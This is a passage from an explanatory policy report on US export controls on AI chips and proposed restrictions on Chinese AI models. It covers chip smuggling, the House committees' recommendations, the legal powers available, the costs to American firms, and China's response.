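The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. A new law will stop the Pentagon from doing business with listed companies in the coming years, though the listing itself is not a sanction. In February 2026 the government published a version that included Alibaba and Baidu, then withdrew it, according to *Chinese Company Names Suddenly 'Withdrawn' From Federal US Government List* (2026). Baidu said it "categorically rejects" the label because its products are for civilian use, and Alibaba planned to sue.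 Diplomacy may have influenced the withdrawal, since Trump and Xi were expected to hold talks that spring.

### Smuggling and self-reliance

Chip controls work only if they keep restricted chips out of China. In April 2025, the Select Committee said that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that were by then restricted. Some of those chips were legal to sell to China when Nvidia designed them for that market, so their use does not prove smuggling. In November 2026, however, AsiaOne reported that renewed attention to unpunished cases of Nvidia chip smuggling was increasing pressure on the Trump administration to act against Chinese technology.

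Nobody has published a reliable count of smuggled chips, but even a small share of Nvidia's output could matter. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's output for 2026 has only 4% of the processing power of Nvidia's. If that is right, and 4% of Nvidia's chips reached China, legally or not, they would add as much computing power as everything Huawei makes.

The main argument against the export controls is that they push China to build its own chip industry. A Chinese developer that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips has to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei money and experience to improve its chips. If Chinese chips eventually catch up, the United States will have lost both chip sales and leverage over China.

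A shortage of chips now seems to be slowing Chinese companies. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers after releasing Kimi K3, and Xi has asked Washington to loosen its controls. But the controls have not given the United States a large lead, since Chinese models were still only months behind four years after the first restrictions.

The evidence that export controls push China toward self-reliance is mixed. China's leaders have called for "extraordinary measures" on chips, but they wanted a domestic chip industry long before the 2022 controls. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, and if Bessent is right that this is because China wants to build its own chips, selling China more of them would not end that effort.

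Both effects can be real because they happen at different speeds. Controls immediately reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers, while a new chip industry takes many years to build. People who expect transformative AI before 2030 therefore have good reason to support the controls, even if they strengthen Huawei later, while those who expect a contest lasting decades have more reason to worry about creating a competitor.

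### What the House report recommends

The November 2026 report by the two House committees makes 12 recommendations, according to Smalley. The House Committee on Homeland Security says they fall under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing threat information and strengthening defenses, penalizing illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies.

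The administration could start on much of this with its present powers, though several of the proposals would probably need a new law to have their full effect:

| Recommendation | Possible under existing powers | Would probably need Congress |
|---|---|---|
| An American open-weight initiative | Sharing federal computers; using the models in agencies | Money for a large new program |
| A sourcing standard and an ingredients list for AI products | Voluntary standards; conditions in federal contracts | A duty on private companies generally |
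| Systematic evaluation of Chinese models | More testing by CAISI | Guaranteed long-term funding |
| No Chinese models in federal contract work | More exclusion orders, one company at a time | A single ban on all of them |
| No Chinese models in sensitive infrastructure | Possibly a Commerce Department order | A ban that would more reliably survive a court challenge |

DHS issued the DeepSeek procurement order under a 2018 law on supply chain security, after a council of federal agencies recommended it. The government could repeat that process for Moonshot or Alibaba, but either company could release a new model long before the process ended.

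Chinese models are hardest to restrict in private power plants and hospitals. In 2024 the Commerce Department used its powers over foreign technology to ban US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and it might try the same with Chinese models. But those powers rest on an emergency law that exempts "informational materials". A company could argue that the exemption covers the published numbers that make up a free model, and no court has clearly settled the question.

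Bessent said in July 2026 that the administration might sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen American technology through distillation, but it had not done so by November 20. Sanctions would hurt a company that depends on foreign customers or investors, but they would not remove the copied abilities from weights that people have already downloaded.

Any bills that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

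### Costs and responses

A ban on commercial use would make some American companies pay more or accept a weaker model. DoorDash told the committees it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, so a ban would affect it only modestly. A start-up that has spent months adapting Qwen and cannot afford a closed model would be hurt more. It would also have to prove where its software came from, which it might not know.

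American developers would gain from these rules, and the House committees consulted some of them. The security concerns may still be valid, but the developers' interest is a reason to check whether each rule fits the risk it is meant to address. A defense ministry has good grounds for excluding models by nationality, but nationality is a poor basis for rules about insecure code or removable safeguards, because American open models have these problems too. A rule requiring every supplier to pass the same security tests would also protect buyers from bad American models and be harder to use as a trade barrier.

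Beijing rejects the restrictions. After the DeepSeek order, its foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", and the Chinese embassy said that politicizing technology would "only stifle global AI advances". The complaint is somewhat persuasive against rules with no clear security purpose, but less so because China requires foreign companies to pass the CAC's political tests before they can offer chatbots there.

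The Chinese government also promised to protect its companies' rights, but it has not announced any retaliation for the order. It could respond by limiting exports of its best models or of the minerals that American manufacturers need. American officials favored disclosure over a ban partly to avoid angering Beijing.

Businesses that use Chinese models mostly defend how they run them. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses "only a limited number", all through approved American providers that keep its data separate. That addresses the concern about data, but the company's statement did not cover how the models behave or whether losing access to future versions would affect it.
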